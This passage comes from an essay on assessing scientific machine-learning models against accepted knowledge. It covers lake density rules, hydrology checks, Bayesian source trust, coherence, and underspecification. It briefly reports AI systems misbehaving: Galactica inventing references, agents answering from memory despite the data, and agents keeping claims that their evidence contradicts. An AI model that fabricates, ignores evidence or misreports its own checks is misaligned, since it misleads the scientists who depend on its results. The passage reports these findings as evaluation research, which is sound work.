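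Karpatne, Watkins and colleagues (2017), in *Physics-guided Neural Networks (PGNN)*, used such a penalty to predict lake temperatures. (A version from 2022 lists Arka Daw as first author.) The heaviest water in a lake sinks to the bottom, so density must not fall with depth. The density ρ of fresh water, in kilograms per cubic metre, depends on its temperature T in degrees Celsius:

ρ = 1000 × [1 − (T + 288.9414)(T − 3.9863)² / (508929.2 × (T + 68.12963))].

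Water is densest at about 4 °C. Suppose a model makes these predictions for a day in July:

| Depth | Predicted temperature | Density (kg/m³) | Fall in density from the depth above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 22 °C | 997.800 | – |
| 5 m | 20 °C | 998.234 | none |
| 10 m | 12 °C | 999.526 | none |
| 15 m | 10 °C | 999.728 | none |
| 20 m | 11 °C | 999.634 | 0.094 |

The water at 20 metres is lighter than the water above it, so it should have risen. This is one violation among four pairs of neighbouring depths. The size of the violation is the average fall in density with depth over all pairs, counting any rise as zero. Here it is 0.094 / 4, or about 0.024. Karpatne and colleagues also averaged over all days. The prediction of 11 °C might be only a degree too high, which would hardly affect the model's overall error.

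One test of the method used 3,000 temperature measurements from Lake Mille Lacs in Minnesota for training. A small neural network given the weather, depth and date had a typical error (root mean square) of 1.18 °C, and on about 73 percent of days its predictions broke the rule that water cannot be less dense than the water above it. Adding a physical simulator's output to the inputs reduced the error, but the network still broke the rule on about 72 percent of days. Also penalizing violations during training lowered the error to 0.73 °C and almost eliminated them. On Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, the three networks had errors of 2.07, 1.93 and 1.79 °C, in the same order.

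Violation counts need careful reading. In the July example, the count is 25 percent if the unit is pairs of predictions, but 100 percent if it is days, because the example covers only one day. A count also gives trivial violations the same weight as serious ones. A later lake study, *Physics-Guided Architecture (PGA) of Neural Networks for Quantifying Uncertainty* (Daw, Thomas and colleagues, 2019), ignored density differences below 0.00001 kg/m³. At 10 °C, that is a temperature difference of about a ten-thousandth of a degree, so a model could still be marked as breaking the rule for an error far too small to matter to fish. The formula also applies only to fresh water. Where the bottom water is salty, warmer water can lie under colder water without rising.

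Some researchers skip the conversion to density and check that temperature never rises with depth. That works in summer, when, according to *Learning to Retrieve for Environmental Knowledge Discovery* (2025), a layered lake has an average temperature above 4 °C and a density difference of more than 0.05 kg/m³ between top and bottom. In winter it gives false alarms, because water at 2 °C is lighter than water at 4 °C and sits above it.

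### Enforcing a law and testing for it

The near-absence of violations at Mille Lacs is weak evidence that the network had learned how lakes work. Karpatne and colleagues counted violations at the same combinations of depth and date, almost 300,000 of them, where they had applied the penalty, so they had trained the network to pass this test. A model could also pass trivially by predicting the same temperature at every depth, which never breaks the density rule.

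Building a rule into a network's structure can prevent violations that a penalty only discourages. Daw and colleagues built a network that predicts density from the surface down and can only add to it at each step. They compared it with a plain network and one trained with a penalty, while randomly switching off a fifth of the connections, a common way to get a range of predictions from one network. On Lake Mendota, the plain network broke the rule that density should not decrease with depth in 32 percent of neighbouring pairs, the penalized one in 34 percent and the restructured one in about 1 percent. This modest disturbance was therefore enough to undo any benefit of the penalty. The restructured network's figure may not have been exactly zero because a further learned step turned density into temperature.

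The errors of the averaged predictions were nearly equal on Mendota, at 1.63, 1.62 and 1.63 °C. On Falling Creek Reservoir in Virginia, they were 2.27, 2.12 and 1.88 °C. Obeying the density rule was accompanied by better accuracy only on Falling Creek.

If a model's structure makes it impossible to violate a law, the model will pass a check for that law whether it is good or bad. Passing shows only that the developers programmed the law correctly. Li and colleagues found this with five versions of a network whose structure conserves water. All five balanced their water budgets to within 0.001 percent of the rainfall, yet each failed between two and six other checks. In one version, adding rain lowered the river flow. They also deliberately built a "cheater", a model that always balances its budget by setting the amount of water stored in the ground to whatever is needed. As a result, the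 ground ends up holding physically impossible amounts of water.

Enforcing a physical law removes one kind of error, but the law has to suit the data. According to *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026), networks that must conserve water can be less accurate than unconstrained ones when their built-in assumptions about the river basin are inaccurate. For example, if rain gauges miss a fifth of the snowfall, a model that conserves the recorded water will predict too little river flow in spring.

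*Physics-Guided Foundation Model for Scientific Discovery* (2025) extended physics guidance from lake temperature to dissolved oxygen, and *Information fusion and machine learning for sensitivity analysis using physics knowledge* (2026) still used the Mendota data and the density rule as a test problem. Neog and colleagues used the rule to test LakeFM rather than imposing it on the model. They compared LakeFM with iTransformer, a general forecasting model, on 100 simulated lakes that were not in LakeFM's training data. In 98 of those lakes, temperature rose with depth less often in LakeFM's predictions than in iTransformer's.

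LakeFM could have failed this test, so the result is better evidence than a pass that its developers had guaranteed. But LakeFM was trained on simulations that follow the same physics, and the test lakes were all versions of one Virginia reservoir, so it may have learned patterns specific to the simulator. A stricter test would train a version of LakeFM without simulations and count the violations in its predictions for real lakes.

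### Checking the outputs

The density rule is an example of checking outputs against a law or bound. This check requires an accepted law and a model that outputs the quantities it covers. The second requirement is often harder to meet. Li and colleagues put 32 river and land-surface models, most of them conventional models built from equations, through 37 checks on the conservation of mass, energy and momentum. They could not score 49 percent of the 1,184 combinations of model and check, mostly because the models didn't output the necessary quantities. A model that outputs only river flow can't fail a test of its water budget, so developers can avoid failures by reporting less. A total can also balance when its parts are wrong. One conventional model, HYPE, balanced its budget while storing 363 millimetres of water in soil that could hold only 320.

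Scientists can also test a model on limiting cases, which are extreme or simple situations with a known answer. For example, a river has to dwindle if it doesn't rain for two years. When Li and colleagues gave this case to a publicly released flood-forecasting network, it kept predicting an almost constant flow of 0.3 millimetres a day. The network had trained on real river basins, not on an invented one with two rainless years, and the researchers had to make up some of its usual inputs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that one can't always tell whether such a failure means the network has the physics wrong or only that the data were unfamiliar. Either way, the failure matters to anyone who wants to use the network in a drought.

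Another approach is to change one input, keep the rest the same and compare the change in the output with what theory predicts. Li and colleagues enlarged the biggest storm in a record up to tenfold. The flood network predicted that only 35 of the extra 526 millimetres of rain would reach the river, although the soil could hold no more than 320. A simple model that conserves water exactly predicted that between 56 and 100 percent of the extra rain would reach the river. When they raised the air temperature, the network's predicted river flow fell, as it should, but by too little in three of five trials.

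A faulty model can pass a check on a single weather record. Li and colleagues built another faulty model, which cannot produce more than a fixed daily flow, and it passed the storm check on 4 of 10 randomly generated records. They therefore require a model to pass on each of three records. They also test the checks themselves on 18 models that are correct by design and 59 that they broke on purpose, to see whether any check fails a correct model or passes a broken one.

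Some checks compare a model's results with what scientists already know. Jakeman and colleagues recommend generating artificial data from a known model and checking whether training recovers the right numbers. If it doesn't, that suggests a fault in the method or the code. Success shows only that the method works when the truth has the assumed form. Scientists can also check whether a model has learned known facts that it wasn't given. LakeFM's internal descriptions of Wisconsin lakes separate those that drain through streams from those that lose water through the ground, even though its training data did not include this classification. But information about a fact can reach a model indirectly through related data, and people can easily see groups in a picture when they know what to look for.

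Outputs can be compared with those of a mechanistic model, which calculates them from known causes, but such a model is a good standard only for the things it is known to get right. On Lake Mendota, the physical simulator had a typical error of 2.77 °C, against 2.07 °C for the plain network. Where their temperatures differed, the network was more likely to be right. On Mille Lacs, however, the simulator almost never broke the density rule, while the plain network broke it on most days.

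The most demanding comparison is with independent evidence, meaning measurements of a different kind that played no part in building the model. Jakeman and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined study of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. Researchers adjust a model until it matches the speed of the ice at the surface. They then check whether it also predicts the speed of the grounding line, where the ice leaves the bedrock and begins to float. A model with the wrong physics could match the surface speeds through a lucky choice of settings, but the same settings would probably not give the right movement of the grounding line. It is difficult to make sure that the evidence is independent. For example, two satellite measurements may share the same faulty correction, so they can agree even though both are wrong.

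### Checking what the model relies on

A model may produce sensible outputs for bad reasons, as the bacteria model did when it relied on the colour of the lamp. Researchers can check for this by hiding one input at a time and measuring how much the error grows, or by using software that scores the importance of each input. Specialists then judge whether the important inputs make sense. Regulators in toxicology have written rules for this kind of expert review.

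Both methods can mislead. If two inputs carry the same information, hiding one may barely change the model's predictions, even though the model relies heavily on both. Explanation tools can be wrong, and even a correct list of important inputs doesn't show whether the model uses them correctly. For example, a lake model could rely on air temperature, as it should, but still predict that the water warms twice as fast as it really does.

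Specialists' judgement is also flexible. When Neog and colleagues removed the oxygen readings from LakeFM's inputs, its temperature forecasts for Lake Suggs in Florida improved. They suggested ecological reasons, such as mixing and local disturbances that make oxygen an unreliable predictor. These may be correct. But if the forecasts had got worse, specialists could have explained that too, using the well-known links between oxygen and temperature. If they can explain any result, the check can't count against the model. Specialists should write down which inputs ought to matter, and in which direction, before they see the results.

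Changing a model's inputs is often more informative than ranking them. The flood network receives both the daily weather and a fixed description of the basin's climate. Li and colleagues found that it responded more strongly to warming when they updated both than when they updated only the weather. Changing the weather alone would therefore underestimate the network's sensitivity to warming, which comes partly from the climate description.

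### A consensus statement from medicine

Medical researchers have tried to combine checks like these into a single procedure. The In Silico World Community of Practice, a network of 747 experts on computer models in medicine, opened a discussion in which 35 of them took part. All 35 supported the result, which Aldieri, Babarenda Gamage and colleagues (2025) published as *Consensus statement on the credibility assessment of machine learning predictors*. It covers models that estimate something hard to measure directly, such as the electrical activity of the heart, and sets out seven steps:

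1. Define what the model is for and the largest error that would still leave it useful.
2. Find a source of true values at least ten times as accurate as that.
3. Measure the model's error in controlled experiments.
4. Identify the possible sources of error.
5. Work out how much each source contributes.
6. Check whether each part of the error follows the expected distribution.
7. Look for biases that could appear in routine use, and for patients outside the range in which the model is valid.

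In the statement's terms, a credible model's error must never exceed the limit from the first step, as long as the model stays within its valid range. This standard is stricter than reliability, which allows a model to be badly wrong now and then. Aldieri and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a model meets this standard, because the proof would take infinitely many experiments. They consider explainability desirable but say it "will not tell us if and when the predictions are unacceptably wrong".

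Established knowledge matters most in the seventh step. A biophysical model rests on explicit causal knowledge, meaning laws that have survived many attempts to refute them. Aldieri and colleagues think this knowledge should ensure that the model includes every input that matters. A machine-learning model rests only on whatever causal knowledge is implicit in its training data. Some quantities can be "silent" in those data, meaning that they affect the outcome but hardly vary there. Suppose researchers train a model to choose drug doses using only data from patients with healthy kidneys. Kidney function will look irrelevant, and the model may then recommend a dangerous dose for somebody with kidney disease.

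The statement offers two remedies. Developers can restrict a model to patients like those in its tests, and widen its use as new test data come in. They can also add a safety layer, which compares each new patient with the training and test patients and warns the doctor or withholds the prediction if the patient is too different. The safety layer may require recording 20 quantities for every patient when the model needs only five, and it helps only if the silent quantity is one of the 20.

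The statement is probably too optimistic about explicit knowledge. In one check, Li and colleagues removed 380 millimetres of water from a basin for irrigation over ten years. Of the 27 models they could score, 20 showed no change in any part of their water budget, and most of those 20 were conventional models built from explicit hydrology. Their builders knew that farmers take water from rivers, but the models left this out. The seven steps rest on expert agreement, and the statement reports no trial testing whether models that pass them make fewer serious errors in clinics.

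### The checks compared

| Check | What it needs | What a pass suggests | What a failure suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of built-in knowledge | Developers' records | The model had access to the knowledge | The model depends on its data alone | The trained model may ignore the knowledge |
| Removal of built-in knowledge | Retraining with a neutral substitute | The knowledge improves the results | The knowledge adds nothing on these data | Removal may also change the number of connections or the amount of data |
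| Law or bound | An accepted law and the outputs it covers | No conflict with that law in the cases tried | An error in the model, or a law that does not apply | Developers may have enforced the law; counts include trivial violations |
| Limiting cases | Situations with known answers | Sensible behaviour at the extremes | Wrong physics or unfamiliar data | Ordinary cases may still go wrong |
| Response to a change | Control over one input and a known effect | The model responds correctly to that input | A missing or distorted relationship | A faulty model can pass a single trial by luck |
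| Recovery of known results | Results that nobody gave the model | The method can find real patterns | A fault in the method, code or data | The results may have reached the model indirectly |
| Comparison with a mechanistic model | A mechanistic model of known quality | The two support each other | At least one of them is wrong | The mechanistic model may be the less accurate one |
| Independent evidence | Measurements of another kind, not used in building the model | The model is right about more than it was fitted to | The model matched its data for the wrong reasons | The two lines of evidence may share a source of error |
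| Inputs the model relies on | Tests on the inputs, and expectations written down beforehand | No obvious shortcut | A shortcut, or an unknown relationship | Explanation tools err, and specialists can explain almost any result |

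## When agreement with accepted knowledge is evidence of reliability

Durán lists signs of reliability but doesn't say how much weight each one deserves or what to do when they conflict. For output checks, probability theory can partly answer these questions by showing when agreement with accepted knowledge should raise trust in a model and when it should make no difference.

von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, distinguish outcome-based from belief-based trust. The makers of a pregnancy test can compare its results with what happens later and count how often it was right. Trust that rests on such a count is outcome-based, and statistical validation produces trust of this kind. Often nobody knows the outcome yet, so people judge a source by how well its claims fit what they already believe. If a stranger says that the Earth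 is flat, most listeners will trust the stranger less. An output check works in the same way.

### Judging a source by its claims

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a simple model of belief-based trust in 2003, which Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, explain and test. A reliable source reports a claim if the claim is true, and not otherwise. An unreliable source reports it with a fixed chance a, whether or not it is true. Before the report, the observer thinks the source is reliable with probability r and the claim is true with probability h. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, then gives

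P(reliable | report) = rh / (rh + (1 − r)a).

The numerator is the probability that the source is reliable and the claim is true. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that the source is unreliable but happens to make the report anyway.

Suppose, for illustration, that chemists think a toxicity model has an even chance of being reliable (r = 0.5). If it is unreliable, it labels a fifth of all compounds toxic, regardless of their actual toxicity (a = 0.2). The model labels a compound toxic, and four-fifths of that compound's chemical family are known to be toxic (h = 0.8). If 1,000 such models each classified one compound from such a family, 500 would be reliable, and 400 of those would label their compound toxic. Of the 500 unreliable models, 100 would do the same. So 400 of the 500 toxic labels would come from reliable models, and the chemists' trust in their model should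 rise from 0.5 to 0.8.

Now suppose the compound is a close relative of table sugar, from a family in which only 1 in 50 is toxic (h = 0.02). A reliable model would predict "toxic" in 10 of its 500 cases and an unreliable one in 100, so the chemists' trust in the model should fall to 10/110, or 0.09. But their belief that the compound is toxic should rise from 0.02 to 0.11, because it is toxic in 12 of those 110 cases, 10 with a reliable model and 2 in which an unreliable model is right by chance.

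A reliable source makes a given report with chance h and an unreliable one with chance a, so the report raises trust in its source only if h is greater than a. The reported claim can be improbable and still raise trust. Suppose biologists give a particular protein a 30 percent chance of being the one a virus uses to enter cells, and a model picks that protein out of 500. If a reliable model would pick it 30 percent of the time and an unreliable one, choosing at random, 0.2 percent of the time, the pick should raise trust in the model from an initial 0.5 to 0.99. This is one reason a match with a specific mechanism is stronger evidence than consistency with what the field accepts, which unreliable models can often achieve by luck.

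Merdes and colleagues point out that real sources don't answer at random. The model assumes that unreliable sources do because the observer doesn't know how they arrive at their answers. It also assumes that a reliable source is never wrong, which is too strict for machine learning. If a reliable machine-learning model is wrong 5 percent of the time, the sugar claim lowers trust to 0.25 instead of 0.09, while the plausible claim still raises it to 0.79. One strange output should therefore count less against a model that is expected to make some errors.

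### Models that learned from the literature

The argument fails if an unreliable model would have produced the plausible claim anyway. Suppose a language model has learned from chemistry papers that most members of the first family are toxic, and it labels a compound from that family toxic 80 percent of the time without analysing it. Then a is 0.8, the same as h. Of the 800 reports of toxicity in 1,000 cases, 400 come from a reliable model and 400 from an unreliable one, so trust stays at 0.5. If the unreliable model gave that label 90 percent of the time, agreement would lower trust slightly, to 0.47.

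Language models are good at sounding plausible. Galactica, a 2022 language model, was trained on about 48 million scientific papers and other reference materials, but according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), it produced false claims in an authoritative tone and invented references. Training on more scientific text can make a model more fluent in a field's language without making each statement more reliable.

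An experiment in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) comes close to measuring a. AI agents answered questions about genes that they were supposed to answer by analysing data. Without any data, they still got 87 percent right. When the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless labels, accuracy without data fell to 27 percent, close to chance, while accuracy with data hardly changed. The agents could analyse the data, but when the names were visible they could also give the accepted answer from memory. A correct answer is therefore much better evidence of reliability when the agent could not have remembered it. If h is 0.9 and r is 0.5, trust after a correct answer is 0.51 when a is 0.87 and 0.77 when a is 0.27.

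The researchers also reversed the data so that it pointed to a different answer. The agents followed the reversed data in 58 percent of runs when gene names were visible and in 93 percent when they were hidden, evidently because memory had been overriding the data when the agents could see the names.

*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) describes a related test in artificial universes, where the evidence may contradict familiar scientific laws. The paper suggests that an agent's knowledge from training speeds up its search for laws if that knowledge is correct, but can lead it towards the wrong law otherwise. The test does not yet compare these agents with a method that lacks such knowledge, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

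Agents sometimes reject what they have been told. In *Position* (2026), five agents received a partly false claim about how to distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. All five rejected the false part after finding that their data contradicted it, but one then defended its own choice of measurement with physics that its data also contradicted. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), an agent proposed a chemical structure that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the experiment showed three. The agent noted the discrepancy and kept the structure. An agent's statement that it has checked its result against the evidence is therefore a poor substitute for a check by somebody else.

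The people checking a model's answer can rely on the same mistaken papers as the model. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a small language model that answered confidently without properly accounting for later corrections to the scientific record. A reviewer who had also missed those corrections would find that the model's answer agreed with what they thought was established.

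Agreement with accepted knowledge is evidence that a model is reliable only if its outputs had a real chance of contradicting that knowledge. Researchers can ensure this by hiding names, as in the gene experiment, or by comparing outputs with results published only after the model was trained. A lake model whose structure enforces the density rule cannot fail the density check, so passing it is little evidence of reliability.

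When a model that usually repeats the literature departs from it, the departure can be evidence that the model is reliable, but only if an unreliable version would rarely make the same claim. The claim that the sugar relative is toxic has a prior probability of only 0.02, yet it would raise trust in the model from 0.5 to 0.80 if an unreliable version would make it only once in 200 times. A model that also invents things, as Galactica did, would make such claims more often, so they would be weaker evidence of reliability.

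### What the check adds to a test score

The same arithmetic shows how an output check and a test score can make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose a model is either genuine, meaning its accuracy comes from relationships that will hold in new cases, or leaky, meaning its score comes from data leakage. Reviewers think the two are equally likely. If 95 percent of genuine models and 90 percent of leaky ones get a high score, a high score raises the probability that the model is genuine from 0.50 to only 0.51.

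Specialists next check whether the model's inputs and outputs make sense. If 80 percent of genuine models and 10 percent of leaky ones would pass, a pass gives

0.95 × 0.80 / (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.89.

Failing the check lowers the probability to 0.19. The check is much more informative than the score here because leaky models rarely pass it but usually score well.

A test score is better than agreement with accepted knowledge at exposing a model that sounds right but predicts badly. The table adds such a model, and reviewers initially think all three kinds of model are equally likely.

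| Kind of model | Chance of a high score | Chance of passing the check | Probability after a high score | Probability after a pass | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 95% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Leaky | 90% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Plausible but inaccurate | 5% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.04 |

Neither test alone raises the probability of a genuine model above one half, but together they raise it to 0.85.

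The benefit depends on how much the field knows. In a young field, specialists may recognise only 30 percent of genuine models as sensible. With the original two kinds of model, a failure then lowers the probability that a model is genuine only slightly, to 0.45, because most genuine models fail too. A pass would still raise it to 0.76. So specialists who know little should not reject a model because it makes no sense to them, but they can still count it as evidence for a model when it does make sense.

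How strongly agreement with accepted knowledge supports a result also depends on the kind of leak. A doctor would probably notice blood-pressure drugs among the inputs of a model for high blood pressure, but a model that has memorized duplicates will give correct answers that look sensible. If 70 percent of leaky models could pass a check against accepted knowledge, passing would raise the probability that a model has no leak only to 0.55.

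The calculation above multiplies the chances, which assumes that among models of the same kind, a model's score doesn't help predict whether it will pass the check. That assumption fails if the specialists see the scores first and judge high-scoring models more leniently. A neural network that supposedly recognised criminals from their faces had an AUC of 0.954, and Durán reports that this strengthened its makers' confidence in its scientific merit.

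### Agreement among several claims

Scientists often compare a model's output with several things they know, and are impressed when they all fit together. Philosophers call this coherence, and have studied whether it is a sign of truth, mostly using examples of witness testimony.

In 1946 C. I. Lewis argued that witnesses who are not very credible on their own can make a story highly probable if they tell it independently, because false witnesses would be unlikely to hit on the same story. Laurence BonJour later claimed that the witnesses need no credibility of their own. Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that they do need some, as Lewis had held, given a standard definition of independence (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*). If a witness's report leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, the witness is equally likely to make that report whether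 the claim is true or false. If two such witnesses are independent, the chance that both make the report is also the same either way, so their agreement leaves the probability unchanged too.

Two witnesses are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning what one says doesn't help us predict what the other will say. Ten papers that all report the result of a single experiment are not independent, so their agreement with a model counts for little more than one paper's would. A thousand outputs of a single network aren't independent either, because they share the same training data and flaws.

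Even when witnesses are independent and fairly credible, more coherent testimony isn't always more likely to be true. *On the Coherence of Higher-order Beliefs* (Schubert and Olsson, 2012) lists the usual assumptions, including that an unreliable witness is as likely to make a claim as the claim is to be true, like someone who picks at random from a police line-up. Suppose two witnesses, each with a 0.50 probability of being reliable, pick the same man out of ten. On these assumptions, the probability that the man is guilty is 0.93, and the probability that each witness is reliable rises to 0.85.

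Two witnesses might instead agree only that the culprit was a man, in a town where 80 percent of culprits are men. Their reports are true with probability 0.95, but the probability that each witness is reliable rises only to 0.53. A common measure of coherence, proposed by Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that the claims are all true by what that probability would be if the claims were unrelated. The line-up reports score 10 and the reports about a man score 1.25. The line-up reports are more coherent and slightly less likely to be true, but they are much better evidence that the witnesses are reliable.

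Olsson's book *Against Coherence* (2005) proves that no informative measure of coherence always tracks truth, even when the witnesses are independent and individually credible. Bovens and Hartmann had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006) gives an example with two sets of three claims. Before any reports, each set has a probability of 0.05 of being entirely true. Strong sources are ten times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false, and weak sources are twice as likely.

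| | Chance that exactly one claim is false | Exactly two | All three | Probability that all are true, strong sources | Probability that all are true, weak sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Set B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

With strong sources, the main worry is a single error, which is less common in set B. With weak sources, two errors at once become a serious possibility, which favours set A. So whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set will be less likely than the other to be true with some sources.

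This result concerns how well several new claims fit with each other. Bovens and Hartmann also show that the problem does not arise for one new claim and a fixed background, where a better fit always makes the claim more probable if the source's reliability stays the same. Most output checks are of this simpler kind, so the impossibility results do not undermine them. Those results are more of a warning to anyone who trusts a set of predictions because they fit together well.

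Coherence may still be a guide to the reliability of sources, which is closer to what an output check is meant to assess. Olsson and Stefan Schubert showed in 2007 that, in a basic case, higher coherence on Shogenji's measure and some others implies a higher probability that the sources are reliable. Schubert later proved that no measure does this in general. In simulations by Staffan Angere, however, higher coherence usually came with a higher probability of truth. Coherence is therefore a useful but fallible guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a lack of coherence is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs.

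### Tested results without a theory

Alex John London argued in 2019 that people should not expect medical AI systems to be explainable, because doctors often can't explain why their own treatments work. Ratti and Zuchowski take up his description of medical knowledge as "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque". Doctors often know that a treatment is associated with recovery without knowing the mechanism or having a theory that predicts the association. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century on this basis.

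London also argues that plausible theories have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, the removal of the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they believed taking out more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but in one trial, participants at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more cancer and more deaths, and researchers had to stop the trial early. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although most of them had a theory behind them. London concludes that careful testing deserves more trust than explanation, and that preferring a less accurate model because people can understand it puts patients at risk.

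A plausible mechanism is weak evidence that a drug works, because biologists can also find one for many drugs that fail. Suppose they can find one for 80 percent of the drugs that work and 60 percent of those that fail. A plausible mechanism would then raise a 10 percent chance of success to only about 13 percent. These percentages are invented, but the high failure rate among drugs with good theories behind them suggests that the real increase is often small. London accepts, however, that theory can justify a decision in structural engineering, where the causes are well understood.

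The best reply is that randomly splitting one dataset to get a held-out score doesn't give the protection that randomization gives a clinical trial. A trial assigns patients to treatments at random, so a difference in outcome is unlikely to come from some other difference between the groups. London himself asks for much more than a held-out score, including tests on several datasets and trials that compare the system with ordinary care. Once a system has passed such a trial for a particular use, a sense check adds little about that use, but most scientific models never undergo a comparable test.

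Theory can also help people foresee when a tested result will stop holding. Ratti and Zuchowski discuss a model that recognises COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough and loss of smell. As the virus mutates, these symptoms may become less common, which would make the model less accurate. A trial from the first year of the pandemic could not have shown this decline. Doctors can foresee it only if they know which symptoms the model uses, or can connect what it has learned with what they know about the disease.

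*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues on practical grounds that even approximate explanations can make teams of doctors and AI systems more accurate. That supports giving doctors explanations, but an explanation can be useful without agreeing with accepted theory.

### Whether the check favours orthodoxy

If scientists trust a model more when its results match their beliefs, they may end up trusting models that share their mistakes. In the sugar example, suppose the compound really is toxic and the model is reliable. The chemists will still cut their trust in the model from 0.5 to 0.09 after its correct answer, and will then give less weight to its later results.

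Merdes and colleagues simulated agents that each received ten reports about a claim from one source. After each report, an agent revised both its belief in the claim and its trust in the source. On average, the agents' final beliefs were about as accurate as those of agents whose trust never changed. When the agents knew beforehand how often such claims are true, they estimated the source's reliability better, but their beliefs became only a little more accurate. If such claims were almost always true or almost always false, the agents relied so heavily on their expectations that they practically ignored the reports. Agents that began with some trust in the source could learn that it was systematically wrong only if they knew how often such claims are true, and even then they often failed.

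The problem can get worse in a group. In simulations by von Sydow and colleagues, networks of 50 agents shared their beliefs, and in some runs the agents split into lasting camps with opposite views. Each camp treated reports from the other side as a sign that the other side was unreliable. The simulated agents had no motives such as pride or career interest, so the split came from the updating rule alone. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) also found conditions in which no strategy for judging the quality of evidence helps.

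Experts may disagree about what the accepted view is. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used language models to map the literature on high-temperature superconductivity, where physicists have long disagreed about the mechanism. The paper reports that the research team could not fully agree among themselves, and it warns that the extracted consensus may inherit the biases of the literature. In a field this divided, a judgment of a model's reliability depends as much on the physicist's own views as on the model. With a = 0.2 and r = 0.5, a physicist who gives a claim a probability of 0.6 should raise trust in the model to 0.75 after it makes the claim, while a colleague who gives the claim a probability of 0.1 should lower trust to 0.33.

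The check does more than protect orthodoxy, because further evidence can change its verdict. Suppose a second, third and fourth model also classify the sugar relative as toxic, and that all four are independent and have the same r and a. Trust in the first model falls from 0.50 to 0.09 after its own result, then rises to 0.35, 0.68 and 0.80 as the others agree. Belief in the claim rises from 0.02 to 0.96. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested whether people revise their trust in this way, and their results supported Bovens and Hartmann's model. The recovery requires the models to be independent, however. Four models trained on the same faulty laboratory records could all make the same false claim, so their agreement would not be evidence for it.

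A direct test works faster. If a laboratory confirms that the compound is toxic, trust in the first model should rise to 0.83, above its initial 0.5, however implausible the claim had seemed. Scientists do lasting damage when they treat a failed check as a reason not to run the test. A claim whose probability has risen from 0.02 to 0.11 is still probably false, but a cheap experiment may well be worth doing, especially if people eat the compound.

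## Controlled experiments on accuracy and fit with known laws

Researchers can measure how accuracy relates to fit with known laws when they know the true law, or when they change a model's input in a way whose effect they know. Such experiments can help show whether a model can predict well without fitting known laws, and whether fitting those laws predicts how well a model will do on new kinds of cases. Both could be true. A model might break a law and still predict ordinary cases well, but the violation could be a sign of errors in unusual ones.

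### Equal scores from different models

An older study explains why a good test score leaves so much open. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training method underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Their simplest example is a simulated epidemic. In the standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everybody can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows at the rate

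β − 1/D.

The early case counts determine only this difference. Suppose it is 0.25 per day. That fits β = 0.5 with D = 4, because 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and it fits β = 0.3 with D = 20, because 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. Both versions predict the same cases in the first weeks, but at the peak the first has about 15 percent of the population infected at once and the second about 53 percent. Since more case counts from the same weeks can't distinguish them, modelers need other information, such as how long patients stay infectious. D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemiologists use such knowledge to constrain the models that inform policy.

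D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real data. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so researchers who build a genetic risk score have to choose one variant to represent each set. The team built 1,000 scores for predicting the pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants. All did about equally well on held-out British people, but a score's accuracy for them was only weakly related to its accuracy for people the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean that the scores came in the same order in both groups of people.

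Neural networks can behave differently even when no one deliberately varies how they are built or trained. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their accuracy averaged 75.9 percent on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7 percent on heavily pixelated photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease also varied more in accuracy on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on images from cameras that were included.

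So models with equal scores can differ greatly. But apart from the epidemic, these experiments did not compare models with any scientific law, and they can't show that such a comparison would have identified the better copies.

### Planetary orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a network against Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect prediction. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it was.

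Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Vafa and colleagues gave the trained network some correct forces to learn from and had it predict the rest. If its orbit predictions rested on something like gravity, a few examples should have been enough. Its forces for our own solar system were poor, even though it had seen 1 percent of the right answers.

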